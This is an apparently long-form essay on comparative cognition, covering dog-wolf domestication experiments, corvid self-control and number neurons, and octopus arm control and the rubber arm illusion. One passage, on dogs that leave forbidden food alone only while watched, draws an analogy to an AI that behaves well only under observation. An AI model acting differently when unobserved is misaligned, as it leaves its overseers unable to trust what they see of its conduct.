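In 2021 Hannah Salomons, Hare and others published a larger comparison, of 44 dog puppies and 37 wolf puppies. They deliberately gave the wolves more human company, with people looking after them for 12 or 24 hours a day from about ten days old. The dogs stayed with their mothers and littermates, and met people mainly during routine care, until they moved to human homes at around eight weeks. Even so, the dogs were about 30 times as likely as the wolves to approach a stranger and, as Science News' *Dogs tune into people in ways even human-raised wolves don’t* reports, five times as likely to approach a person they knew. They were also better at following hints, and the team took this as support for the domestication hypothesis.

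Hansen Wheat, van der Bijl and Wynne (2022), in *Rearing condition and willingness to approach a stranger explain differences*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. Of the 31 dogs in the pointing test, 18 had already moved into human homes, and only those 18 did significantly better than the wolves. Following a point also meant walking up to a stranger, which might have deterred the wolves. Twelve other wolves had been too nervous to test. A statistical model based only on each puppy's willingness to approach a stranger accounted for the pointing scores as well as one based only on species.

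In *Response to Hansen Wheat et al*, Salomons, Smith and colleagues (2023) looked only at the 13 dogs still living with their litters.

| Puppies | Number | Average age | Correct when a person pointed | Correct when a person placed a marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs still with their litters | 13 | 7.6 weeks | 70.5% | 85.9% |
| Wolves of similar age | 5 | 8.4 weeks | 60% | 56.7% |
| Older wolves | 13 | about 12 weeks | 57.7% | 56.4% |

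None of these dogs had moved to a human home, so such a move can't explain the marker scores. The pointing scores are less convincing because five wolves are too few for a reliable comparison, and the dogs' lead over the older wolves is statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction (p = 0.048).

Salomons and colleagues reply to the objection about shyness by pointing out that every puppy had first passed a memory test that also required it to walk up to a bowl near the experimenter, and that dogs and wolves did equally well on it. But they concede that species and willingness to approach strangers are too closely correlated in these data for a statistical model to separate their effects.

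So breeding probably makes young dogs better at using human hints, but it is unclear whether they understand the hints better or are just less afraid of the person giving them. The distinction matters a great deal to psychologists, but less to someone who only needs the dog to follow a pointing gesture.

The gap may also close with age. In *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures* (2009), Gácsi and colleagues found that eight-week-old wolves struggled and bit their handlers more than dogs did, but followed nearby pointing about as well. At four months, the wolves were far behind dogs at following brief, distant pointing, but adult wolves could follow it.

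Wolves also need intensive contact with people from their second week of life to accept them as companions, whereas in some dog breeds the period for forming such bonds lasts up to 16 weeks. Udell and colleagues propose that an animal learns to follow human gestures by first accepting people as companions and then learning from experience that following their hands leads to food. On this account, breeding matters largely because it reduces the amount of early contact an animal needs, which would explain why an ordinary family can raise a dog, while raising a wolf is close to a full-time job.

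### Giving back the ball

In the object-choice task, an animal gets fed for doing what the person suggests. Overseers more often need an animal to stop doing something or give something up, which is a harder test.

In *Comparing the tractability of young hand-raised wolves (Canis lupus) and dogs*, Ujfalussy, Virányi and colleagues (2020) studied tractability, meaning how easily people can control, handle and direct an animal. They compared 16 wolves and 11 dogs, all raised by hand, and for some tests added 12 dogs raised by their mothers.

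The wolves differed most clearly from the dogs when an experimenter threw a paper ball and tried to get it back. The wolves returned it less often than either group of dogs. Four of the 16 wolves growled, snapped or showed other aggression when the experimenter reached for it, and none of the dogs did. But the wolves sat for food almost as readily as the dogs, let people muzzle them about as easily, and for the first few months came just as quickly when called. Ujfalussy and colleagues suggest that wolves resist mainly when a person stands between them and something they want.

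Breeding would then be most useful when the animal and the person want different things. A test of sitting for treats would have missed most of the difference between dogs and wolves.

Dogs raised by their mothers fetched the ball and came when called about as well as those raised by hand, so upbringing seems to have made little difference for them. The wolves' results are harder to interpret, partly because many of the wolves moved to an animal park before the later tests, though not before the ball test. Modern wolves may also be more wary of people than the ancestors of dogs were, because humans have probably been selecting wolves for fear and avoidance ever since domestication began. If so, the comparison overstates how much domestication changed dogs.

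Adult animals show a similar pattern. In *Dogs wait longer for better rewards than wolves*, dogs and wolves at a research centre had to wait for a familiar person to exchange their food for something better. The dogs held out for 66 seconds on average and the wolves for 23. The study tested only five dogs and eight wolves, but the centre keeps both under similar conditions. In *Wolves lead and dogs follow, but they both cooperate with humans*, both species worked with a human partner to pull in food, but the dogs more often went along with the person's choices and the wolves more often challenged them.

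A dog may obey its owner's rules without adopting them as its own. Udell and colleagues describe experiments in which dogs left forbidden food alone while their owner watched, but most ate it readily once the owner looked away or something blocked her view. An owner who judged her dog only by its behavior in front of her would think it more obedient than it is. The same worry applies to training an AI's character.

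### Reading a dog's face

The evidence so far is about how well the animals read people. Whether people can read dogs is a separate question, since a dog could be easy to direct and still be hard to read.

Amici, Waterman and colleagues (2019), in *The ability to recognize dog emotions depends on the cultural milieu*, showed photographs of dogs, chimpanzees and humans to 89 adults and 77 children aged five or six. Each face was happy, sad, angry, fearful or neutral. The researchers classified the animals' emotions by what was happening when each photograph was taken, so an angry dog was one that was attacking another dog or about to. Adults rated the emotions in 30 pictures and guessed the situation in which each had been taken. Children named the emotion in 15 pictures.

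The adults were non-Muslim Europeans with and without dogs, Muslims who had moved to Europe, and Muslims living in Morocco. Amici and her co-authors chose these groups because Europeans commonly treat dogs as part of the family, while people in traditional communities in Muslim countries rarely do. Both non-Muslim European groups read dogs better than both Muslim groups, and owning a dog made no detectable difference. Growing up where dogs are common seems to have mattered more than having one at home.

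Something other than experience with dogs could have contributed to the gap on dog faces, because the Muslim adults also did worse on the human faces. That was probably because all the models were white, as Amici and colleagues say. The groups didn't differ on chimpanzee faces, but this doesn't rule out another cause, because everyone did badly on those and there was little room for a difference to show.

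All groups of participants, even the Moroccan children, recognised anger in dogs as accurately as in humans and more accurately than in chimpanzees. Happiness was also easier to recognise in dogs than in chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are more closely related to humans and have more similar facial muscles, which would predict the opposite. *Comparing emotion inferences from dogs (Canis familiaris), panins (Pan troglodytes/Pan paniscus)* also found that people read dogs better than chimpanzees and bonobos, and concluded that exposure to a species outweighs shared anatomy. That fits the results for macaque faces. But dogs are domesticated as well as familiar, and people may have unintentionally bred them for faces that humans can read easily.

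Good scores on photographs may also be a poor guide to what people do with a live dog. Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne, psychologists at Arizona State University, tested whether people judge a dog's mood from the dog or from its surroundings. Molinaro filmed her father with his dog Oliver (Science News, *You might be reading your dog's moods wrong*). Some scenes were meant to please Oliver, such as the offer of a treat or his leash, and others to displease him, such as a mild scolding or the appearance of a vacuum cleaner. In the first experiment, people watched the clips with and without the background. In the second, the researchers edited the clips so that Oliver's reaction to something pleasant appeared next to something unpleasant, or the reverse (ASU News, *Think you understand your dog?*, 2025).

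Viewers mostly judged Oliver's mood by the situation he appeared to be in. They called him agitated when he seemed to be reacting to the vacuum cleaner, and happy and calm when the same behaviour seemed to be a reaction to his leash.

The experiments used only one dog, Oliver, and nobody knows for certain what he felt. Judging by the situation is reasonable, since most dogs do like walks. Viewers were probably asking how they, or a typical dog, would feel in that position, which is close to prediction by simulation and often gives the right answer. It fails when the dog is not typical, perhaps because it is in pain or afraid of the leash. Owners most need to notice that something is wrong in those cases, but they will miss it if they judge only by the leash.

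### Owners' confidence and dog bites

Molinaro told BBC Science Focus in *Think you understand your dog?* that people think they can easily tell what their dog is feeling. This is a plausible impression, not a measurement of how well people's confidence matches their accuracy.

People's overconfidence about predicting dogs seems likely to show up in bites. Hospital studies of bitten children generally find that most knew the dog, which was often their family's own. An adult who leaves a child alone with a dog presumably doesn't expect it to bite, so many of these bites must have surprised the adults.

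Familiar dogs cause a high share of bites to children, but children also spend far more time with dogs they know. As an invented example, if familiar dogs caused 75 of every 100 bites and children spent 20 hours near them for every hour near strange dogs, an hour with a familiar dog would be 85% less risky than an hour with a strange one. The high share is therefore compatible with owners reading their dogs quite well.

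Even slight overconfidence can be dangerous, though. If 1,000 owners were each certain that their dog would never bite and ten were wrong, their confidence would exceed their accuracy by only one percentage point. But an owner who is certain has no reason to stay in the room when a toddler visits, while one who thinks there is a 1% chance of a bite may stay.

Children may be worse at recognising when a dog is a threat. Amici and colleagues cite earlier research in which children often mistook an angry dog's face for a happy one, although the children in their own experiment recognised anger well. The photographs in that experiment may explain the difference, because they showed dogs with upright ears and short hair, and the angry dogs were attacking or about to attack. A floppy-eared family dog that stiffens over its food bowl gives a less obvious warning.

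### What breeding changed

The best evidence that breeding can change how an animal responds to people comes from a long-running experiment in Russia, in which breeders selected silver foxes for tameness and against fear and aggression. Scientific American's *Did Dogs Gain Their Social Intelligence By Accident?* describes how the foxes came to seek out human company, lick their caretakers and wag their tails. They also followed human pointing more accurately than foxes from an unselected line, although nobody had bred them for that. Dogs' skill with human gestures may likewise be a by-product of selection for calmness around people.

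The experiments with wolves mostly measure how the animal responds to people, such as whether it approaches, waits, follows a pointing gesture or gives up a ball. They give fairly good evidence that selection for life with humans makes an animal more responsive to direction and correction, though early contact with people is still necessary.

It is much less clear whether selection also makes an animal easier to read. The foxes' tail-wagging suggests that it might, since people already know that signal from dogs. But the studies of dog faces included no wolves, so they can't separate the effects of breeding and familiarity. A better test would show people silent clips of wolves and dogs raised the same way, with everything but the animal cropped out, and ask them what the animal will do next and how sure they are.

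## Crows and ravens, which match apes with a different brain

Apes, monkeys, dogs and wolves are mammals, so their brains follow the same general plan as ours. Corvids, the family that includes crows, ravens, jackdaws and jays, have brains built on a different plan. Their ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and the part of the brain that does most of a crow's thinking looks very little like a human cortex. Yet corvids do about as well as apes on many tests of reasoning and self-control, so they are a good case for asking how much similar function helps an observer when most of the architecture is different.

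### The bird forebrain

In mammals, the cortex is responsible for much of perception, memory and planning. It is a sheet of cells, and most of it has six layers. In the textbook account, signals from the senses reach a middle layer, pass to the upper layers and leave through the lower ones. Cells stacked above one another form a column and process the same small part of the input, such as one patch of the visual field.

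The cortex develops from the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. Birds have a pallium of about the same relative size as mammals do, but its cells form dense clusters instead of a six-layered sheet. Birds also lack the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of our brains.

Around 1900 the German anatomist Ludwig Edinger took most of the bird forebrain for an overgrown striatum, a deeper structure that he and others associated with instinct. This view left birds very little brain for thinking, so people expected their behaviour to be rigid. Later work showed that most of the structure was pallium, and in 2004 an international group of neuroscientists renamed its regions. The early prediction from brain anatomy failed partly because anatomists had misidentified the parts. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that one of the renamed regions,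 the nidopallium caudolaterale, works much like the mammalian prefrontal cortex and is essential for planning and self-control.

The two kinds of forebrain look more alike under a microscope. In 2020 Martin Stacho, Onur Güntürkün and colleagues used polarised light to trace nerve fibres in the brains of pigeons and barn owls. In areas that process the senses, the fibres ran in two directions at right angles, much as fibres run along and across the layers of a mammal's cortex. The team also found small circuits that repeated across these areas. The *NSF Workshop Report*, a 2025 review of research on animal intelligence, takes such findings to imply that birds process information in functional columns, as mammals do. But the evidence comes mainly from sensory areas, and neither pigeons nor barn owls are corvids.

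Birds and mammals could have inherited these circuits from their common ancestor or evolved them separately. Three papers in *Science* in 2025 investigated this by comparing how forebrains develop and which genes their cells use. Fernando García-Moreno's group studied chicks, geckos and mice, and found that the neurons of corresponding sensory circuits form at different times and in different parts of the embryonic brain, which suggests that the circuits evolved separately. Henrik Kaessmann's group found that chickens share most types of inhibitory neuron, which dampen the activity of other cells, with mammals and reptiles. Excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, had changed much more outside the region around the hippocampus. Stein Aerts's group compared the stretches of DNA that switch genes on, and found that the neurons in one part of the chicken's pallium most resembled those in the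 deep layers of mammalian cortex.

Birds and mammals therefore seem to have inherited many of the same cell types and then separately evolved similar circuits from them. *Connectomes* describes the only map of long-range connections in a bird's forebrain, which was made from pigeons. The map shows groups of closely linked regions joined through a few busy hubs, and mammalian brains have the same kind of network. Whether a crow's architecture is like ours therefore depends on the scale of the comparison. The layout of its forebrain is very different, but some of its cell types, its local circuits and probably its overall network are similar.

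### A prediction from brain size

Brain volume is a much cruder measure of architecture, but it is easy to obtain for many species. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues tested whether it predicts self-control. They gave two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species, of which 23 were primates and only seven were birds. Absolute brain volume best predicted a species' performance. Brain size relative to body size did not significantly predict performance across all the species, although it did among primates.

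In one of the tasks, the animal first learned to take food from the middle of an opaque cylinder by reaching in through one of its two open ends. The experimenter then replaced the cylinder with a transparent one. The animal could now see the food directly in front of it, but had to go round to an opening instead of reaching straight ahead and hitting the wall. Each animal had ten attempts, and its score was the share in which it went to an opening without first touching the front of the cylinder.

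Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues gave the same task to five ravens, ten jackdaws and ten New Caledonian crows (*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, 2016). The table shows the birds' scores beside some from the 2014 study.

| Species | Correct | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368 cm³ |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 cm³ |
| Orangutan | 99% | 377 cm³ |
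| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 cm³ |
| Bonobo | 95% | 341 cm³ |
| Coyote | 95% | 85 cm³ |
| Gorilla | 94% | 490 cm³ |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 cm³ |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89 cm³ |
| Dog | 79% | 87 cm³ |
| Wolf | 77% | 127 cm³ |

The three corvids had the smallest brains of these animals, yet the jackdaws did slightly better than gorillas, whose brains are 94 times as large. Brain volume did predict scores among the ten bird species tested in the two studies. It seems to be a useful predictor within a group of related animals but not between groups, which is perhaps unsurprising, since relatedness is also a good guide to short-term memory among primates.

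The ravens and chimpanzees both got everything right, so their scores don't show that they have equal self-control. A harder task might reveal a difference. The jackdaws and gorillas had nearly the same score. The jackdaws made three errors in 100 attempts, and some of the corvids' few errors looked more like exploration than a failed grab at the food.

Experience can also affect the result. An animal that has never seen glass or clear plastic may bump into the cylinder because it doesn't know something transparent can be solid. The corvids had been around transparent surfaces since they were young. Four of the seven bird species in the 2014 study improved over their ten attempts, which suggests they were still learning about the cylinder. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, had already questioned whether tasks like these show how self-control evolved. Beran reserves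 the term for giving up a smaller reward now for a better one later, whereas the cylinder task only requires the animal to hold back a useless movement.

Birds did worse on the other task of 2014. An experimenter repeatedly hid food under one cup, then moved the food to another while the animal watched. Animals that went back to the first cup failed. In a later analysis of these results, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reports that only monkeys and apes did better than chance. However, each animal had only one attempt, and the task also required it to follow a person's hands. Sarah Jelbert and colleagues studied 14 New Caledonian crows that had all failed a version of the task. They trained some of the crows to watch food in a moving human hand, and others to hold back an impulse in a task without hands. Only the crows that had practised watching hands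 improved. A human tester might easily overlook that crows, which have no hands, need practice to follow them.

### Counting neurons

Kabadayi and colleagues suggested that the number of neurons might explain the corvids' scores better than brain volume. Volume is a poor guide to that number because neurons can be large and sparse or small and tightly packed. Researchers had already found that the relationship between brain volume and neuron number differs among mammals, but testing the idea required neuron counts from birds.

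Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues provided those counts about two months later. They dissolved the brains of parrots and songbirds, which include corvids, into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counted the nuclei in small samples. Chappell (2016) explains in *Bird brains* that the birds had about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size, and had a larger share of them in the forebrain. Chappell suggests that flight favoured light, densely packed brains. When researchers reanalysed the cylinder scores, success rose roughly in line with the number of neurons in the pallium.

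Kabadayi and colleagues turned to neuron numbers only after brain volume had failed to predict the scores, so their explanation was partly made after the fact. But they did so before they had the counts for birds, which could have come out low. The counts confirmed their guess about corvid brains but could not show that neuron numbers would predict the score of an untested species. Neuron numbers also matched the scores only loosely. Ravens have about 1.2 billion neurons in the pallium and rhesus macaques about 1.7 billion in the cortex, yet the ravens scored 100% and the macaques 80%.

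Parrots offered a good test of whether neuron numbers were what mattered, since they have about as many neurons in the pallium as corvids, packed about as densely. In *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor*, Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017) predicted that, if so, parrots would do about as well as corvids and apes. They tested 38 parrots of four species. The parrots averaged 45%, against 96% for the corvids, and even the best species, the great green macaw, scored 59%.

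Parrots explore things with their beaks, and some of the touches counted as errors were nowhere near the food. When the researchers counted only touches aimed at the food, the average rose to 57%, still far below the corvids. The parrots also improved with practice, even though they had already spent two months working with people through a clear plastic panel. The task may be a poor measure of self-control, as the paper's title implies. If so, the corvids' high scores are also weaker evidence that they match apes.

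Great tits, which have far smaller brains than crows, also did well in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*. Cats matched the top scorers in *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, and the researchers thought the size of the apparatus mattered more than the size of the brain. Neither brain volume nor total neuron count has reliably predicted how a new species will do. The size or wiring of particular brain regions might be a better predictor, but researchers have that data for only a few birds.

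### How crows and monkeys represent number

Predictions from function have been more accurate, and the clearest example is how animals judge number. In experiments that began with monkeys, the neurobiologist Andreas Nieder and his colleagues showed an animal two groups of dots, separated by a pause. The animal had to respond if the groups had the same number of dots. The researchers varied the size and arrangement of the dots so that the animal could not rely on comparing how much of the screen they covered.

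In 2002 the team reported that many neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex each fired most for a particular number of dots. A neuron that fired most for four dots fired less for three or five, and even less for two or six. In 2015 Helen Ditz and Nieder found neurons that behaved the same way in the nidopallium caudolaterale of crows.

Both species also follow Weber's law, meaning that how easily they can tell two amounts apart depends on the ratio between the amounts and not on the difference. Choosing the larger of 4 and 6 dots is about as hard as choosing the larger of 8 and 12, because both pairs have a ratio of 2 to 3. People follow the same law when they judge a number without counting.

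The law follows if an animal's estimates get less precise as the numbers grow. Suppose its estimates of any number typically vary by 15%, or 0.6 for four dots and 1.2 for eight. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the animal should perform as follows.

| Choice | Difference | Ratio | Expected to be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 6 | 2 | 1.5 | 97% |
| 8 or 12 | 4 | 1.5 | 97% |
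| 8 or 10 | 2 | 1.25 | 85% |

The neurons show the same pattern. Those tuned to larger numbers respond to a wider range of nearby numbers, so a neuron tuned to five overlaps more with neurons for adjacent numbers than a neuron tuned to two does. On a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios are equal distances, the response curves all have about the same width.

Because of this shared code, researchers could look in crows for specific things they had already found in monkeys. Monkeys never trained to judge numbers have number neurons, and in 2018 Nieder's group found them in untrained crows too. Monkeys treat an empty screen as a very small quantity, so they confuse no dots with one dot more often than with two. In 2021 the group reported that crows do the same, and that their neurons represent zero as next to one. Someone who knew only that crows lack a layered cortex would have had no reason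 to expect these results.

However, the shared code is narrow. A crow that follows Weber's law when judging numbers of dots may not be able to add, and an observer can't use the law to infer what the crow wants. Following the law may not even indicate a particularly humanlike mind, because honeybees and fish also judge quantities by ratio, and an artificial network trained only to recognise objects developed units that respond selectively to particular numbers of items.

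Crows also closely match primates in working memory, the ability to keep several things in mind for a short time. In *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity*, Balakhonov and Rose (2017) adapted a test used with macaques. Two carrion crows saw between two and five coloured squares, which disappeared and then came back with one colour changed, and the crows had to peck the changed square. They got about 95% right with two squares but only about 57% with five. Balakhonov and Rose put the crows' capacity at about four items, as in monkeys and humans. In both crows and macaques, the two sides of the visual field had largely separate capacities, so squares on the left hardly interfered with memory for those on the right.

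But by the standard of signature testing, the crows only partly matched the monkeys. They did better than the monkeys with few squares, then got worse more sharply once there were too many. It isn't clear whether this difference reflects a different kind of memory, a loss of motivation or some detail of the two experiments.

### Ravens and apes on the same battery

Researchers who test one skill at a time tend to choose skills that a species is known for, such as tool use in New Caledonian crows, so a battery of tests covering many skills is fairer. Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted a set of tasks designed for chimpanzees, orangutans and young children. The physical tasks included tracking hidden food, comparing quantities and using clues such as a rattle to work out which of two cups held food. The social tasks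 included following a person's gaze, using a pointing gesture and learning from a demonstration.

Eight hand-raised ravens took the battery at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months of age, choosing by pointing or pecking with their beaks. Their overall performance hardly changed with age, so by four months they already had most of the abilities that the battery measures. They matched the apes at comparing quantities, which was their best area, and at reading a person's intentions. They scored slightly below the apes on causal reasoning and communication, and clearly below them on spatial tasks, such as following a cup as it changed places with others.

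Pika and colleagues expected the ravens to do better on social tasks than on physical ones, because ravens live in changing groups and form long partnerships. The ravens did about equally well on both. Their weakness at spatial tasks was more surprising, because ravens fly acrobatically and depend on finding food they have hidden. So forecasts based on how ravens live were not much more accurate than forecasts based on brain volume.

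One proposed explanation is that the ravens saw the experimenter as a competitor for the food. If so, they may have understood where the food was but been distracted by the person moving it. The two people who tested the ravens had also raised them by hand. Parrots in a similar study, whose testers had not raised them, performed at chance on every scale. Pika and colleagues suggest that this difference in familiarity may explain some of the difference between the species. Long acquaintance might therefore change what an animal is willing to show people, as well as how well people read it.

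The comparison is also statistically fragile. It compares eight ravens from four families with well over a hundred apes from an earlier study. Pika and colleagues report that the gap between ravens and apes depends significantly on the type of task, but the result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059).

### Guarding food from an unseen rival

Ravens hide surplus food, and other ravens steal it. A raven benefits from knowing when a rival is watching, but it could tell this just from the direction of the rival's head. In 2016 Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Cameron Buckner designed an experiment in which ravens could not see a rival's head.

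Researchers put ravens in a room with a window, which could be covered, onto the room next door. When the window was open and a rival was on the other side, the ravens hid their food faster and went back to it less often than when the window was covered. Going back to improve a hiding place may give it away. Each raven then learned to look through a peephole in the cover to see where a person was hiding food next door. In the final test, the researchers covered the window, opened the peephole and played recorded raven sounds from the other room, which was empty. The ravens guarded their food as if a rival could see them. When the peephole was shut, the same kind of sounds did not have this effect.

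People would probably have predicted this correctly. Someone who imagines hiding money while a thief may be at the keyhole would want to be quick and not go back to check. Asking what would best protect the food gives the same answer, so this case can't show whether simulation or rationality predicts better. Both work here because a person can easily recognise the raven's problem and aim.

It is less certain what the ravens understood. They had never lost food to a rival at the peephole, so they could not have learned the danger that way. They most likely generalised from having looked through the peephole themselves, which would be a modest form of simulation. The result is some evidence that ravens take account of what others can see, but it falls well short of showing that they understand that a rival can have a false belief.

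Experiments with scrub jays also suggest that the birds draw on their own experience. *Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026) reports that jays later moved their food if another bird had watched them hide it, but only if they had previously stolen food from others. Some researchers doubt that this requires any understanding of rivals. In 2012 Elske van der Vaart and colleagues built a computer model in which simulated jays moved their food simply because being watched made them stressed, and it reproduced much of the real birds' behaviour. A later experiment with real jays did not support the stress explanation. But in 2021 Piero Amodio, Nicola Clayton and colleagues tried to repeat several findings about how Eurasian jays protect their food, and found little evidence that the jays responded to what a rival could see or wanted to eat.

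Even if the raven result holds up, it may not extend far beyond hidden food. Natural selection could have given ravens a specialised skill for dealing with thieves, just as it gave Clark's nutcrackers a memory for thousands of hiding places. In *Why are ravens smart?*, Bugnyar (2023) favours a broader explanation based on the social life of ravens without a territory. These ravens meet many others at feeding sites, remember former companions for years and take sides in other ravens' fights. This social life would give them reasons to keep track of one another beyond protecting food, but it doesn't establish how widely they use the skill.

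### Where corvids and apes part

An observer who knew only that ravens match chimpanzees on the cylinder task would probably expect the two to make similar choices when waiting for food. *Self-control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* (Miller, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) reviews tests of this kind of waiting. In one kind of test, the animal receives a piece of food and can later exchange it for something better if it has not eaten it. Some birds hold the first piece in their beaks while they wait, and one carrion crow waited ten minutes.

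But corvids wait more readily for better food than for more of the same food. With a delay of only two seconds, crows were almost 15 times as likely to make the exchange for better food as for a larger amount. The difference was small in ravens. Chimpanzees were tested only with larger amounts, and they did better than the birds.

A person has reason to wait for either two pieces of cheese or one piece of a nicer cheese. A bird that carries food away in its beak and hides it may have less use for the second piece, and Miller and colleagues suggest that corvids may choose smaller amounts because they are easier to carry and store. If so, the birds have enough self-control to wait but don't always have a motive to. A test of self-control alone would not show this, and an observer who predicted a crow's choice by imagining her own would be wrong for a reason that has little to do with how the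 bird's brain works.

Comparisons of waiting times across species can be misleading. Researchers often report the longest delay that any animal tolerated, so the figure for a species may describe its most patient member. An African grey parrot waited fifteen minutes, compared with ten for the crow, but the parrot had learned to obey the word "wait".

Corvids also respond differently to people than to each other. Young ravens follow the gaze of other ravens several weeks before they follow a human's, and even after that they follow ravens more often. A tester who used only human cues would underestimate how well they follow gaze. The same may be true of some primates, because rhesus macaques follow each other's gaze better than ours.

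### A small number of birds

Many of these conclusions rest on a few animals in a few laboratories. Miller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 years of research on how corvids' minds develop and found 47 papers, with a median of 12 birds per study. The papers cover 16 of the 139 corvid species, and 45% of them include the common raven. Researchers collected the data for 21 of the papers in Austria. Corvid species also differ a good deal, so one can be a poor guide to another. On the cylinder task, the two jay species in the 2014 study did much worse than the ravens and crows tested two years later.

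The review does find one parallel with primates. Young corvids learn to keep track of hidden objects in roughly the same order as young apes and human infants. First they find something partly covered, then something fully covered, and later something moved while it was out of sight. Along the way, many of them make the same mistake as infants and keep searching in the old hiding place after watching somebody move the object to a new one. Dogs and cats, which are much more closely related to us, don't seem to make this mistake. Although a shared error would normally suggest a shared mechanism, this one may not have the same cause in crows as in infants, because Jelbert's crows overcame it by learning to watch human hands.

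### Keeping track of wild ravens

Ravens can't do people much harm, so their keepers need few safeguards. Observers rely heavily on records to predict what ravens will do outdoors. At a wildlife park in the Austrian Alps, ravens steal food from the enclosures of wild boar, bears and wolves. Bugnyar's group has marked ravens there and, since 2008, recorded almost daily which are present. The records cover about 650 birds. Roughly a third come only occasionally, another third stay for some weeks at a time, and the rest come almost every day, some for more than ten years. An observer can use these records to say which ravens are likely to come the next day.

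Corvids also seem to keep track of individual people. Jackdaws recognise them and learn from one another whom to avoid. John Marzluff and colleagues at the University of Washington wore a caveman mask while trapping wild crows. For years afterwards, crows scolded anyone who walked past in that mask, including people who had taken no part in the trapping.

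## Octopuses, whose brains evolved separately from ours

Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher who studies octopuses in the wild, thinks they are probably "the closest we will come to meeting an intelligent alien". The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived some 600 million years ago. In *The Mind of an Octopus*, Godfrey-Smith describes it as probably a flattened, wormlike creature without much of a brain. Large brains evolved later, separately on each branch. Crow and human brains, by contrast, both descend from the brain of an early vertebrate and still share many types of cell.

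Predictions based on humans and other vertebrates should therefore be less accurate for octopuses than for any animal discussed so far, but several have been correct.

### A nervous system mostly in the arms

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, less than half the number in a raven's pallium alone. Among invertebrates, only other cephalopods, such as squid and cuttlefish, come close. In *Review Essay*, a blog post about Godfrey-Smith's book *Other Minds*, kingcnut quotes a breakdown of the neuron count by the philosopher Sidney Carls-Diamante. The underlying counts date from the 1960s, so the figures are approximate.

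| Part | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Central brain | 45 million | 9% |
| Optic lobes, which process vision | 120 million | 23% |
| Arms | 350 million | 68% |

An octopus's arms can do a good deal by themselves. Each sucker may contain 10,000 neurons and can taste as well as touch. A surgically removed arm still reaches and grasps. When an octopus pulls in food, one wave of muscle activity travels inward from the tip of the arm and another travels outward from the base. The arm bends where they meet, forming a temporary elbow, so the brain doesn't have to work out where the elbow should go.

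A thick nerve cord runs down the middle of each arm. Olson, Schulz and Ragsdale, in *Neuronal segmentation in cephalopod arms*, found that the cord's neurons lie in separate segments, between seven and eight for each sucker. Many robots modelled on octopus arms also consist of repeated segments, each controlling its own slice of the arm. In the real arm, however, nerves that leave the cord at neighbouring points go to different parts of the muscle, so several segments have to act together to move one slice. The nerves from each sucker also keep their spatial order inside the cord, which therefore contains a map of the sucker. In squid, Olson and colleagues found clear segments in the arms and in the sucker-covered ends of the tentacles but not in the bare tentacle stalks, so segmentation seems to be linked to having suckers.

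Anatomy can't show how independent the arms are in a living animal, especially since a large bundle of fibres also connects them to the brain. In 2011 Tamar Gutnick and colleagues tested whether the brain could direct a single arm. An octopus had to steer one arm through a transparent maze to reach food. At one point the arm had to leave the water, which made its chemical sensors useless, so only the eyes could guide it. Nearly all the octopuses learned to do this, though it took them a long time. Even then the arm seemed to feel its way in places, and Godfrey-Smith concludes that the brain sets the overall path while the arm handles the details.

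The arms also work together in a fairly regular way. Gendreau, Boucaud and colleagues (2025), in *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms*, let 14 octopuses search by touch for objects inside an opaque dome of rock. In 117 trials, the octopuses brought in additional arms 394 times, most often the arm next to the one already in use. An observer could use this pattern to predict which arm will come next without knowing anything about nerve cords. The pattern may also have little to do with nerve cords, since the neighbouring arm is usually closest to the object.

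All this makes an octopus's movements hard for a person to simulate. The nearest human equivalent may be feeling for keys in a bag while thinking about something else, but human fingers can't taste what they touch. A person may do better at guessing what the whole animal is trying to do, because that requires understanding its aims rather than how its arms work.

### The rubber arm

In the rubber hand illusion, a person looks at a fake hand while her own is hidden, and an experimenter strokes both at the same time. Most people come to feel that the fake hand is theirs, and their bodies react when someone threatens it. Mice and macaques show similar effects, which they and humans may well have inherited from a common ancestor.

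Someone who knew only how an octopus is built would probably have expected the illusion to fail. Cadete and Longo (2025), in *Body ownership*, point out that octopus arms work largely without vision and that the octopus brain lacks the orderly body maps found in the mammalian cortex.

Kawashima and Ikeda (2025), in *Rubber arm illusion in octopus*, tested the rubber hand illusion on plain-body octopuses. They hid one of the animal's arms behind a partition and left a soft model arm in view. According to Scientific American's *Freaky 'Rubber Hand' Illusion Works on Octopuses, Too*, they stroked both arms together for about eight seconds, then gripped only the fake arm with tweezers. The octopus pulled back its real arm in 79% of these trials, changed posture in 56%, changed colour in 47% and fled in 25%.

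These reactions almost disappeared when the researchers stroked the two arms out of time, didn't stroke them at all, or put the real arm in a different posture from the fake one. The real arm moved in at most 10% of those trials. The same changes weaken the illusion in people, so the prediction from humans was right about both when the effect would occur and when it would fail. By the standard of signature testing, this is better evidence of a shared function than passing an intelligence test would be. The wormlike ancestor had no arms, so the function must have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, as similar circuits seem to have done in birds and mammals.

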